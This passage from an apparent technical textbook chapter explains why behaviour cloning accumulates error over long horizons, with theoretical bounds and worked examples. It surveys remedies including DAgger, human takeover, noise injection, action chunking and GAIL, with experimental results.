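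Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied behaviour cloning in these cases. They compare policies by squared Hellinger distance, which measures how differently two policies distribute probability over whole runs. It is 0 if each run has the same probability under both policies, and 2, its maximum, if no run is possible under both. If the best policy in the class is at a squared distance of ε² from the demonstrator, a good learner should find a policy about that close. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that cloning with log loss can instead end up at a squared distance of order ε²H, until this nears the maximum, however many demonstrations it has.

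Log loss can lead a learner to choose the wrong policy. Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and the learner has only two policies to choose from. The first copies the demonstrator perfectly except in one unusual kind of run, which occurs once in 1,000 runs. In those runs it gives each of the demonstrator's actions a probability of only 1%. The second gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 99.6% at every step of every run.

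The first policy fails in at most 0.1% of runs. Its average log loss per step is 0.001 × 4.6, or 0.0046. The second policy's average loss is about 0.0040, so the learner picks it. That policy makes at least one mistake in about 33% of runs of 100 steps and in about 98% of runs of 1,000 steps. Collecting more demonstrations would only make this choice more likely. Log loss heavily penalises a policy that gives low probabilities to the demonstrator's actions, even if only in very rare runs, so the learner picks a policy that makes small errors everywhere instead.

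The problem is worst when an otherwise excellent policy gives zero probability to something the demonstrator does, because the loss then becomes infinite. If the demonstrator's exact probabilities are available, as they may be when copying another model, mixing a little of them into the learner's own during training avoids this. Mixing does not remove the dependence on the horizon H, though. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can lose a factor proportional to H. In their example, even the best policy's distance from the demonstrator shrinks exponentially with the horizon, and they leave open whether a more realistic example would give the same result.

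In principle, a learner can avoid the extra factor by using the ρ-estimator, which compares every pair of policies on whole runs with a score that limits the influence of any single run. It finds a policy within a constant factor of the best one, regardless of the horizon. But it has to search for a policy and that policy's strongest rival at the same time, which makes it impractical for large networks. For a simplified family of text generators, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with the horizon, assuming that a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as researchers believe.

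Experiments in simulation suggest that misspecification matters in practice. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, trained a demonstrator to make a simulated two-legged walker run and a simulated dog and humanoid walk. The demonstrator could see the full state of the simulated body. The clone received only its three most recent observations, which did not always reveal that state, so it could not copy the demonstrator exactly.

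Song and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps and rescaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. Execution error rose strongly with the horizon for behaviour cloning and less strongly for DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks when the clone could represent its demonstrator. Song and colleagues conclude that misspecification may be a more fundamental reason why cloning gets worse over longer horizons than errors from having too few demonstrations.

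The comparison is suggestive, but the two sets of experiments also differed in their tasks, demonstrators and losses. For example, Song and colleagues trained with squared error, while Foster and colleagues mainly used log loss. A more direct test would vary only what the clone can observe. The explanation matters in practice because more recordings of the same kind would fix a shortage of data but would not give the clone information that its observations leave out.

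### Why continuous actions are harder

The bounds from Ross and Bagnell, and from Foster and colleagues, rely on the clone often choosing exactly the demonstrator's action. That is realistic for a choice between three lanes, but a clone will almost never match a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which a clone trained on n demonstrations can come within about 1/n of the right action but has a 100% error rate if only exact matches count. The clone then disagrees with the demonstrator at the first step, so an argument based on when they first disagree gives no useful bound.

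With continuous actions, how far the clone drifts depends on how large its errors are and whether the system shrinks or magnifies them. A hanging pendulum is stable because it returns to rest after a small push, while a broom balanced on a palm is unstable because it tips further unless the hand corrects it. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong definition of stability, in which the effect of any disturbance shrinks exponentially over time.

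A system absorbs the clone's small errors if it is stable while the clone is controlling it. In that case, Simchowitz and colleagues show that execution error is at most a fixed multiple of demonstration error, provided the policy does not change too abruptly from one state to the next. But a system that is stable when left alone and under the demonstrator's control can still become unstable under the clone's.

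They prove that this can happen with any learner that relies only on recordings and produces what they call a simple policy, one that looks only at the current state, responds smoothly to changes in it, and has the same randomness in its actions in every state. For the hard problems they construct, some learners achieve a small demonstration error ε, but every learner limited to simple policies has an execution error of at least about 1.05^H × ε, up to a cap, on at least one problem. At that rate, a deviation of 0.0001 would grow to 0.013 after 100 steps and to 1.7 after 200, unless it reached the cap first. More demonstrations reduce ε, but if ε is inversely proportional to their number, the learner needs about twice as many for every 14 steps added to the task.

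### Two systems that look the same

The proof uses two systems that produce identical demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The state has two coordinates, x for the position sideways from a path and y for the position along it. At each step, the controller chooses a pair of adjustments, u and v. One version of the pair, with numbers chosen from the range that the proof allows, is

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u,\qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

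$$\text{System 2:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u,\qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

where x′ and y′ are the positions at the next step. Both systems settle towards zero if the controller does nothing. In the first, the factor of 1.4 would push x away from zero on its own, but the link between x and y brings it back.

The demonstrations for both systems start on the path, with x = 0. Each system's demonstrator chooses u = −0.6y and v = 0, which cancels the sideways push from y and keeps x at zero. The recordings from the two systems are therefore identical, and none shows how the demonstrator would respond to a sideways deviation.

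A clone that copies this behaviour on the path still has to respond somehow when x is not zero. If its response is smooth, then close to the path it adds roughly some multiple a of x to its choice of u. Substituting this into the two systems gives

$$\text{System 1:}\quad x' = (1.4 + a)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{System 2:}\quad x' = (a - 0.9)\,x$$

The demonstrators use a = −1.4 in the first system and a = 0.9 in the second, and each removes the deviation in a single step. If the clone uses the first demonstrator's value in the second system, it multiplies the deviation by −2.3 at every step. The opposite mistake multiplies it by 2.3. No value of a shrinks the deviation in both systems, because both factors would have to lie between −1 and 1, and they always differ by 2.3. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives factors of 1.15 and −1.15, so a deviation of 0.001 still grows to more than 1 in 50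 steps.

Either system would stay stable if the clone did nothing, but its actions on the path would then differ from the demonstrator's. When the clone copies the demonstrator there, it cancels the link between y and x that kept the first system stable.

The proof also needs the clone to make a first sideways error, since it would otherwise stay on the path. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore add another region of starting states in which the demonstrator's action follows a complicated curve. The clone can learn this curve only approximately from a limited number of demonstrations, so it leaves the region slightly off the path. The rest of the proof joins the regions smoothly and shows that the deviation still grows when the clone's policy is not exactly linear.

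Because the recordings are identical, other ways of learning from them do not help. These include inverse reinforcement learning without further practice in the environment, and reinforcement learning from fixed recordings, even when the learner knows the reward. A learner that knew which system it faced could restrict itself to policies that keep that system stable.

### Exceptions, and a stronger result for unstable systems

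More complicated policies can avoid the exponential growth in this example. A policy can use action chunking, committing to several actions before observing the state again, which gives a stable system time to settle. Policies that respond abruptly, or whose randomness depends on the state, can also work. Diffusion policies have this kind of randomness, which may help explain why they sometimes beat regression even when the demonstrations show only one option.

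Random choices do not entirely remove the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues study a broad class of smooth random policies, using a measure of execution error that gives extra weight to rare large failures. They prove that this error either grows exponentially or, as demonstrations are added, falls more slowly than demonstration error.

They also ran several methods on a system built from their proof. Ordinary cloning with squared error got worse at staying on the path during training, even as its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy did better, and carrying out its actions in chunks of four or eight did better still. Purely random actions scored better than every trained policy because the stable system absorbed them, but the score measured only sideways deviation, so this does not make random actions a good way to imitate. The experiment confirms that the exponential growth can appear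 in practice, but the system was designed to produce it, so the results are weak evidence of how often it occurs in ordinary robots.

Demonstrations that include corrections can also remove the problem. If the demonstrator's states are spread widely enough around the path, for instance because small random disturbances keep pushing it off course, the recordings show how it corrects deviations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the execution error of plain behaviour cloning then grows at most in proportion to the horizon, provided the demonstration error is small and the demonstrator keeps the system stable. This holds even if the system is unstable without control.

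Without that kind of data, imitation is harder still in unstable systems that are stable only while the demonstrator controls them. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems of this kind in which execution error is at least of the order of 2^H × ε, up to a cap. At that rate, an error of 0.001 would grow to about 1 in ten steps. This lower bound applies to every method that learns only from recordings, including those that use chunking, memory or diffusion. But the proof requires a system with many coordinates, at least 43 for a horizon of 100 steps, and in some simpler unstable systems a clever policy can still control the error.

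### How the results fit together

The results differ mainly in their assumptions about the kind of action, the stability of the system and whether the learner can represent the demonstrator. The table lists each result's assumptions and how fast the error can grow under them.

| Result | Actions | Stability | Can the learner represent the demonstrator? | Growth with the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
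| Ross and Bagnell | Discrete | Not required | Not required | At most eH² for a given error rate e |
| Foster and colleagues | Discrete | Not required | Yes, with shared parameters | None if the range of total reward is fixed |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Discrete, such as words | Not required | No | Squared distance can be about H times the best available |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, simple policies | Continuous | Stable alone and with the demonstrator | Yes | Can reach 1.05^H times demonstration error |
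| Simchowitz and colleagues, any policy | Continuous | Stable only with the demonstrator | Yes | Can reach 2^H times demonstration error |
| Simchowitz and colleagues, widely spread demonstrations | Continuous | Stable with the demonstrator | Close enough for a small demonstration error | At most proportional to H |

The exponential results describe the hardest problems in a family, so they do not imply that every clone with continuous actions will fail this way. In Walker2d, which has continuous actions, Foster and colleagues found almost no growth in error over horizons of up to 500 steps. But the horizon-free theorem does not fully explain that success, because it relies on a kind of exact matching that Simchowitz and colleagues show is impossible for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions.

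A robot arm trained to copy a person usually has continuous actions and a policy that cannot represent the person's behaviour exactly. None of these theorems gives a horizon-free guarantee when both are true. The developer can measure directly how the error grows by running the policy on tasks of increasing length.

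## Ways to keep the agent close to the demonstrated path

Demonstrations usually don't show a clone how to return to the demonstrated path after leaving it. Developers can record such recoveries by asking the demonstrator what to do in the situations the clone reaches, or by disturbing the demonstrator during recording so that it has to recover. In some systems, the clone can also stay close to the path without these recordings by observing its surroundings less often.

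### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act and save every situation it reaches.
3. Have the demonstrator label each of these situations with the action it would have taken.
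4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

The clone stays in control during step 2. A person labelling a drive turns the wheel as if they were driving, but the car follows the clone. In an optional version, the car follows the person with probability β at each time step and the clone otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. This stops the first, weakest policies from filling the data with situations that a better policy would never meet.

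Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The policy was a linear formula that set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. A person supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

Ordinary cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after 15. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that switches at random between the policies from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

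In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the cloned Mario often got stuck right up against one. DAgger soon added this situation to the training data, along with the action the planner would take there. The stages were about 4,250 units long. After 20 rounds, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units when β halved each round, and 2,980 when the clone acted alone from the second round on.

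### What one wrong action can cost

DAgger helps most when the demonstrator could still rescue the run after a mistake. Foster and colleagues measure this with a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the demonstrator then takes over:

$$\mu = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\left[\,Q_t(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q_t(s,a)\,\right]$$

Here Q_t(s, a) is the expected total reward from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in situation s and the demonstrator controls every later step. If a car drifts towards the edge of an empty road, a good driver can steer back within a second, so μ is small. μ is larger on a cliff road, where one wrong turn can end the drive.

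To see how μ enters the bound, imagine that the clone drives the first part of a run and the demonstrator drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the clone would choose a different action at that step, and then it costs at most μ. Let e′_t be the probability of such a disagreement at step t in the situations that the clone itself reaches, and let e′ be the average over the run. Moving the handover from the start of the run to the end gives

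$$\text{execution error} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mu\,e'_t \;=\; \mu H e'$$

This bound replaces one factor of H in behaviour cloning's quadratic bound, eH², with μ. The two-minute drive has 1,200 decisions, a cost of at most 1 per step and an error rate of 0.001. If the demonstrator can undo any mistake at a cost of five steps, so μ is 5, the execution error is at most 6 steps, or 0.6 seconds of driving. If a mistake can ruin the whole drive, μ is 1,200 and the new bound is no better than the old one.

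The new bound, however, requires e′ to be small in the situations the clone reaches, whereas cloning keeps e small in those the demonstrator reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell prove that DAgger achieves a small e′ if some policy in the class fits the combined data from all the rounds well. After enough rounds, at least one trained policy has an error rate, in the situations it reaches itself, barely above that of the best fit. The proof requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to μH, but the kart needed only 15 for laps of about 1,000 decisions.

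DAgger's advantage in these bounds comes partly from comparing it with an outdated analysis of cloning. When the agent can earn a reward of up to 1 at every step and μ is a small constant, DAgger's error bound grows in proportion to the horizon. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the bound for cloning with log loss grows no faster. They also prove that no interactive method can improve on this in the worst case without further assumptions about the policy class.

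The case for interaction is therefore strongest where those conditions fail. When Song and colleagues gave the clone less information than its demonstrator had, error grew less with the horizon under DAgger than under cloning. For continuous actions, the exponential lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply only to learners that rely on recordings of the undisturbed demonstrator, so they don't cover DAgger, which gathers other data.

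### Letting a person take over

DAgger is harder to use with a human demonstrator and a real machine. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) list three problems: people find the labelling tedious, the robot may enter dangerous states, and the developer has to retrain the policy repeatedly. Some developers limit the retraining by collecting data in a few large batches. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), which trained a two-armed robot to fold boxes and hang up jackets, an operator corrected 60 runs per task in each of two rounds.

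The labels may also be poor. People steer by watching how the car responds and adjusting, but under DAgger their steering may have no effect on the car. If control switches at random between the person and the clone, the steering feels delayed. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that pilots tend to overcorrect when they sense they have lost some control of an aircraft. Raising β, the chance that the person has control, gives the person better feedback, but the data then contain fewer of the clone's mistakes, and at β = 1 the method is just behaviour cloning.

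HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) instead lets the person decide when to take control. The clone drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then drives back to safety without interruption and returns control to the clone. Only the person's actions during these recoveries enter the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars on a two-lane road. All the policies started from 10,000 labelled actions, and the interactive methods then added about 2,000 in each of five rounds. In the first 5,000 steps of testing, the cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once, and the HG-DAgger policy never. The cloned and DAgger policies each hit one simulated car, and the HG-DAgger policy hit none. Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be statistically convincing.

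HG-DAgger also did better in the simulations, which covered more driving. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, as the person's share of control fell from 85% to 44%. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag spoiled the labels, but they did not test this separately.

Human takeover is now common in robot learning, including for vision-language-action models (robot policies built on pretrained image-and-text models). *RoboPrompt* (2026) started with one such model, π0.5, and 100 demonstrations for each of three real-world tasks: inserting bread, hanging up a cup and pushing a ball. A person steered the robot with occasional hints instead of taking full control, and the model then trained on the steered runs. Each round of training raised the success rate and reduced the steering needed in the next round.

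The number of takeovers can also indicate when to stop collecting data, as *DeMaVLA* (2026) suggests for a robot that folds clothes. This works only if the operator stays equally attentive, since a bored or overconfident operator would also intervene less.

An operator usually takes over after something has visibly gone wrong, so the data may not show what the robot should have done a few seconds earlier. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), a system for a robot with a many-jointed hand stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds, and the operator chooses which one to restart from. The robot returns to that position, and control of the hand passes gradually to the operator over two seconds to avoid a sudden jerk. This works when the objects can also return to their earlier positions, but not when, for example, a drink has spilled. In *Correct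 Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator can also step in before an error happens.

*BEE* (2026) finds that human corrections are reliable along some dimensions of an action and variable along others. For example, a person guiding a plug into a socket may place it accurately from side to side but vary the speed of the approach. Copying every part of a correction equally can therefore teach the robot noise. The proportion of corrections in the data matters too. In notes on imitation learning, Shurui Liu warns that a large set of old demonstrations can drown out rare corrections, while too many corrections can make the policy worse at the normal task.

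The operator has to notice danger and react in time, and often has to watch one robot continuously. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) proposes calling the operator only when measured contact forces differ from predicted ones, so that one person can supervise several robots.

### Disturbing the demonstrator

Noise injection records how a demonstrator recovers from errors without letting an unfinished policy control the machine. While the demonstrator performs the task, software adds a small random disturbance to each action before the machine carries it out. The machine drifts slightly, the demonstrator corrects it, and the recording captures the correction. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN similar training examples, but the correct steering was calculated from geometry rather than supplied by a demonstrator.

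The recording must contain the demonstrator's intended action without the disturbance. If a driver steers 2 degrees left and the software adds 3 degrees to the right, the car turns 1 degree right, but the correct label is still 2 degrees left.

Laskey and colleagues developed DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) to choose the noise automatically. DART trains a policy on initial demonstrations and measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's. It then adds noise with the same pattern, so if the policy makes larger errors in steering than in speed, DART disturbs the steering more. The developer can also scale up the noise, because the final policy may drift further than these measurements suggest.

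In Humanoid, a simulated walking task, DART matched DAgger's final performance in about a third of the computing time. During data collection, DART's disturbances reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%, whereas the partly trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator. A real robot could therefore fall repeatedly while collecting data with DAgger but only wobble occasionally with DART.

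Four people also trained a real Toyota robot to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a bottle of mustard. With 40 demonstrations per policy, ordinary cloning succeeded in 49% of attempts. DART succeeded in 79% when the noise had three times the measured variance, and in 72% when it had six times. The stronger noise may have kept people from responding as usual, which DART's theory assumes they do.

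Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, asked when simple noise of a fixed size is enough. Their answer depends on stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states s and s′ and actions a and a′. The system is stable in their sense if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that

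$$\lVert s_t-s'_t\rVert \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert s_1-s'_1\rVert + C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert a_k-a'_k\rVert$$

The first term limits the lasting effect of a different starting state, and the second limits the effect of different actions. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, for example, a single action error of 0.1 moves the next state by at most 0.1, and the state ten steps after that by at most 0.035. Even if the agent makes an error of 0.1 at every step, the state never deviates by more than 1.

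Noise injection only requires the system to be stable while the demonstrator controls it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if half the recordings have noise, execution error is at most a constant times H/σ² times the demonstration error on this mixture, where σ is the size of the noise. The result requires the policies and the system to respond smoothly, and σ to stay below a limit that depends on how smooth they are. Like Simchowitz and colleagues' result for widely spread demonstrations, it rules out exponential growth in execution error, even in systems that would be unstable without control.

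The noise and a clone's mistakes both enter the system through actions, so the noise moves the system most in the directions where mistakes grow fastest. The recordings therefore contain the most corrections for those directions, and the noise does not have to push the system in every direction.

The undisturbed recordings are also necessary. Suppose the demonstrator always moves straight to a target and stays there. If every recording has noise and each action has many components, the machine nearly always ends up about σ away from the target. Without even one undisturbed run to reveal the problem, a clone could match every recording and still act wrongly at the target, where it will spend most of its time.

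Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the simulated runner HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, in runs of 300 steps. DAgger and DART collected their demonstrations in five rounds, while fixed noise needed only one. On HalfCheetah, fixed noise performed about as well as DAgger and DART when it was large enough. On Humanoid, both could do worse than fixed noise, because DAgger's early policies performed poorly and DART shaped its noise too aggressively. Recording the disturbed actions as labels ruined performance on HalfCheetah.

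In the earlier DART experiments, fixed noise had produced unsafe policies. The size of the noise could explain much of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results. Laskey and colleagues used noise with a variance of 1 in each of Humanoid's 17 controls, which gives a typical total size of about 4.1. Zhang and colleagues used at most 0.25 and left half the runs undisturbed. If the controls had the same units, the earlier noise was at least 16 times as large. Zhang and colleagues' demonstrators were trained networks, which respond to a disturbance the same way every time, while a person may tire or overcorrect. The mustard-bottle test is therefore better evidence about recording people.

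### Committing to several actions

Action chunking leaves the demonstrations unchanged and has the policy carry out several predicted actions before it takes another observation. Frequent feedback, which engineers usually expect to improve control, helps only if the agent responds to it correctly. A clone that has learned the wrong correction increases its error each time it responds to a new observation, so observing less often can reduce the error.

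The two systems that produce identical recordings show how chunking can help. Suppose the clone is in System 1 but has learned the correction for System 2, and it starts 0.001 to the side of the path. If it checks its position at every step, its deviation is multiplied by 2.3 each time and exceeds 1 after nine steps.

Now suppose the clone looks once and plans 20 actions as if it were in System 2, where a single push of 0.9x would return it to the path. It therefore plans that push and no further sideways correction. The push is wrong for System 1, and after four steps the deviation reaches about 3.1 times its original size. But System 1 is stable when left alone, so the deviation then shrinks to 0.38 times its original size by the end of the chunk. After five chunks, or 100 steps, less than 1% of it remains. Chunks of ten actions would be too short, because the deviation would still be 1.8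 times its original size when the clone looked again and repeated its mistake.

Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system is stable when left alone and the policy's chunks are long enough, its execution error is at most a constant times its demonstration error, however long the task. The chunk length needed grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. The theorem also assumes that the planned actions would stabilise some imagined system, as the clone's plan does for System 2, but this system need not resemble the real one. Predicting many actions is not enough if the agent carries out only the first before looking again.

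An experiment on the simulated wrench task used a trained policy as the demonstrator, gave the clones the full state and removed all randomness from the demonstrator's choices to rule out other explanations. Carrying out slightly more actions between observations greatly improved success, while predicting more actions had a smaller effect. Success fell again with very long chunks, since a robot carrying out 32 actions at 20 per second goes 1.6 seconds without a new observation.

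Chunking suits this robot arm because the policy outputs target positions for the hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand to them. The controller makes the system that the policy commands stable. HalfCheetah has no such controller, and chunking performed very badly there. Even with a stable arm, the robot cannot react during a chunk if someone moves the object it is reaching for. Liu describes a common compromise in which the robot carries out only the first few predicted actions, but carrying out too few loses the stabilising effect of chunking.

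### What each remedy requires

The table compares what each method asks of the developer.

| Method | The demonstrator's part | Does the unfinished policy act during training? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Labels the situations the clone reaches, over several rounds | Yes | Mistakes must be recoverable, and labels must be accurate without full control |
| Human takeover | Watches and takes control when needed | Yes, until the person steps in | The person must notice danger and react in time |
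| Noise injection | Performs the task while software disturbs its actions | No | The demonstrator must keep the disturbed system stable |
| Action chunking | Nothing beyond the original recordings | No | The system must be stable without feedback |

DAgger is easiest to use when the demonstrator is a program and the clone runs in simulation. The program can label any number of situations, and crashes do no harm. In a similar approach, on-policy distillation, one language model writes text and is trained on a second model's evaluation of it.

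Action chunking is the easiest remedy to try on a robot arm with good low-level control, because it works with existing recordings. If the machine would fall over without constant correction, the developer needs to collect new data through noise injection or interaction with the demonstrator.

With only 50 demonstrations of the wrench task, Zhang and colleagues found that adding a little noise to half the runs helped when combined with chunking. But noise makes long chunks harder to learn, because the policy has to predict later actions that correct disturbances which had not yet happened when the chunk began.

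## Matching whole trajectories by practice in the environment

A learner can also learn to stay on the demonstrated path by practising until its whole runs resemble the demonstrator's. The demonstrator only has to make the original recordings, but the learner usually needs a lot of practice.

### Measuring where an agent spends its time

Suppose a car can only be in the middle of the road, on the verge or in a field. Each time it drives straight on in the middle, the wind has a 10% chance of pushing it onto the verge. From there, steering back returns it to the middle, while driving straight on takes it into the field, where it stays. The demonstrator always steers back from the verge. The learner behaves identically in the middle but steers back from the verge only 90% of the time.

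The table shows the average percentage of steps that each spends on each combination of place and action, in 100-step runs that start in the middle.

| Place and action | Demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, straight on | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| Verge, steering back | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| Verge, straight on | 0 | 0.6 |
| Field, stuck | 0 | 33.8 |

The learner would choose the wrong action only 0.9% of the time in the situations the demonstrator met, yet it spends a third of its steps in the field.

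Each column of the table is an occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy produces when it acts:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} P_\pi(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version for endless runs in which later steps count for less. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the occupancy measure determines the expected total reward:

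$$J(\pi) = H\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

A learner with the same occupancy measure as the demonstrator therefore earns the same total, even if nobody knows what the reward function is.

Matching a limited number of recordings exactly would be a mistake. Most possible combinations of state and action never appear in the recordings, so the learner would have to avoid all of them, including the harmless ones. Ho and Ermon instead train a classifier to measure how similar the learner's distribution of states and actions is to the demonstrator's.

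### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Their method, known as GAIL, borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another learns to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy produces behaviour. The classifier, or discriminator, receives a state and an action and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that they came from the learner. Each round of training has four steps:

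1. The learner acts with its current policy, and the software records its states and actions.
2. The training algorithm adjusts the classifier slightly to raise D on the learner's steps and lower it on the demonstrator's.
3. Each of the learner's steps earns a temporary reward of −log D, which is high if the step looks like the demonstrator's.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy slightly to raise the total reward over the run.

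The next round begins with new recordings and a new reward, because the policy has changed. In symbols, GAIL looks for a solution to

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; E_\pi[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi^*}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi)$$

where π* is the demonstrator's policy, Ent(π) measures how random the learner's actions are, and λ sets how strongly training favours randomness. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. Without that term, they prove, the policy that solves the problem is the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrator's by a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

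With unlimited data, the best possible classifier outputs

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a) + \rho_{\pi^*}(s,a)}$$

For driving in the middle of the three-place road, D is 60.2 / (60.2 + 91.0), or about 0.40, so each such step earns about 0.92. Steering back from the verge earns 0.98. Only the learner drives straight on from the verge or sits in the field, so D is 1 there and the reward is zero. If the learner drives into the field, it loses the reward for every remaining step, so reinforcement learning makes it steer back more often. Once the two occupancy measures match, D is one half for everything the learner does, and every step earns 0.69.

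### Results with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained a demonstrator policy by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The table gives results for five tasks, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other four, a simulated body has to move forward.

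| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4 | 101 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 84 | 108 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1 | 101 |
| Hopper | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| Ant | 4 | 39 | 76 |
| Ant | 25 | 77 | 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13 | 107 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 59 | 108 |
| Reacher | 4 | 82 | −61 |
| Reacher | 18 | 98 | 89 |

GAIL's advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Reacher was the exception, and with four demonstrations GAIL did worse there than random actions.

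Each demonstration contained only about 50 pairs of states and actions, so four of them gave the clone about 200 examples. Except on Reacher, each figure comes from a single trained policy, which makes the results noisy. On the Walker task, the clone's raw score fell from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,264 with 18. The demonstrators were also programs rather than people. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on artificial and human demonstrations and concluded that the artificial ones are a poor substitute for human data.

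GAIL also needed far more practice than demonstration. The HalfCheetah policies practised for 25 million steps and the Humanoid policies for 75 million, about as many as the demonstrators had needed to learn from the true reward. A real robot acting 20 times a second would have to run nonstop for about two weeks to complete 25 million steps. Ho and Ermon suggest starting from a cloned policy to shorten the practice.

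During practice the learner also makes real mistakes. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* notes that this can be dangerous on physical machines and can take a lot of resources in simulation. In the survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, six of the seven methods classed as adversarial train by interacting with the environment.

### Comparing methods by what they match

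*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) places cloning, DAgger and GAIL in one framework. It defines a moment as the average of some function over a policy's runs, such as the share of steps spent on the road verge. If the learner matches the demonstrator's average for every function in a set that includes the true reward, it must perform equally well.

GAIL matches moments of possible single-step reward functions. Cloning and DAgger match moments of Q-functions, which give the expected total reward from a step onwards. Cloning compares actions in situations the demonstrator encounters, while DAgger compares them in situations the learner encounters. The table lists the access each method needs and the most reward the learner can lose, up to a constant. Here ε is the remaining mismatch per step, and μ is the reward lost through one wrong action if the demonstrator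 then takes over.

| Method | Practice in the environment | Further answers from the demonstrator | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | εH² |
| DAgger | Yes | Yes | εμH |
| GAIL | Yes | No | εH |

A cliff example shows how GAIL avoids cloning's extra factor of H. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps, and a wrong first action sends the agent over the edge for the rest of the run. A clone that makes this mistake in 10% of runs has an average mismatch of only 0.001 per step, because the mistake occurs at one step in 100. But it loses about ten steps per run on average. GAIL's classifier also receives the steps that the learner spends at the bottom of the cliff, so the same policy has a mismatch of about 0.1. To reduce the mismatch to 0.001, the learner has to fall in only one run in 1,000, so it loses about 0.1 steps per run on average.

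Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, these bounds take the mismatch as given and do not guarantee that training will make it small. When one error can ruin a whole run, the learner must make errors less and less often as runs get longer to keep the mismatch small. Swamy and colleagues therefore say that neither DAgger nor GAIL is a complete solution for such tasks.

GAIL's learner may also face a much harder search. If there are five possible actions at each of 20 steps, and every sequence of actions leads to a different situation, there are about 95 trillion possible runs. A learner that is given the right situations one at a time makes only 20 choices among five actions.

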